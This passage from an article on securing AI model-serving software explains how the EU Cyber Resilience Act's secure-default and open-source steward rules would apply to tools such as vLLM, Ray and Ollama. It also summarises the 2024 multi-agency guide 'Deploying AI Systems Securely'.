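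Most of the Act's other requirements begin on 11 December 2027, when manufacturers will have to supply products with a secure default configuration and protection against unauthorised access. Where appropriate, they must also turn on automatic security updates and let users opt out. A company that sold a serving product with its login turned off would probably have to justify that choice to a regulator, which the developers of Ray, Ollama and MLflow did not have to do when they chose their defaults.

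The Act treats open-source projects more lightly and exempts free software that nobody supplies as part of a business. An organisation that gives lasting support to open-source software meant for commercial use, without selling it, counts as a *steward*. Stewards must have a security policy, cooperate with the authorities and report exploited flaws in software they help to develop, but they can't be fined. Red Hat, which sells a packaged version of vLLM, is probably a manufacturer, and the foundation that hosts the project is probably a steward. A university lab that runs vLLM only for its own research has no duties under the Act, even if its server is open to the internet.

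In April 2024 the US National Security Agency and partner agencies in the United States, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published *Deploying AI Systems Securely*, a guide for organisations that run AI systems developed by somebody else. Its recommendations include authenticating callers, limiting permissions, protecting the network boundary and installing updates promptly. The guide is not legally binding, so whether a lab follows it depends on the lab, its university and its research funders.
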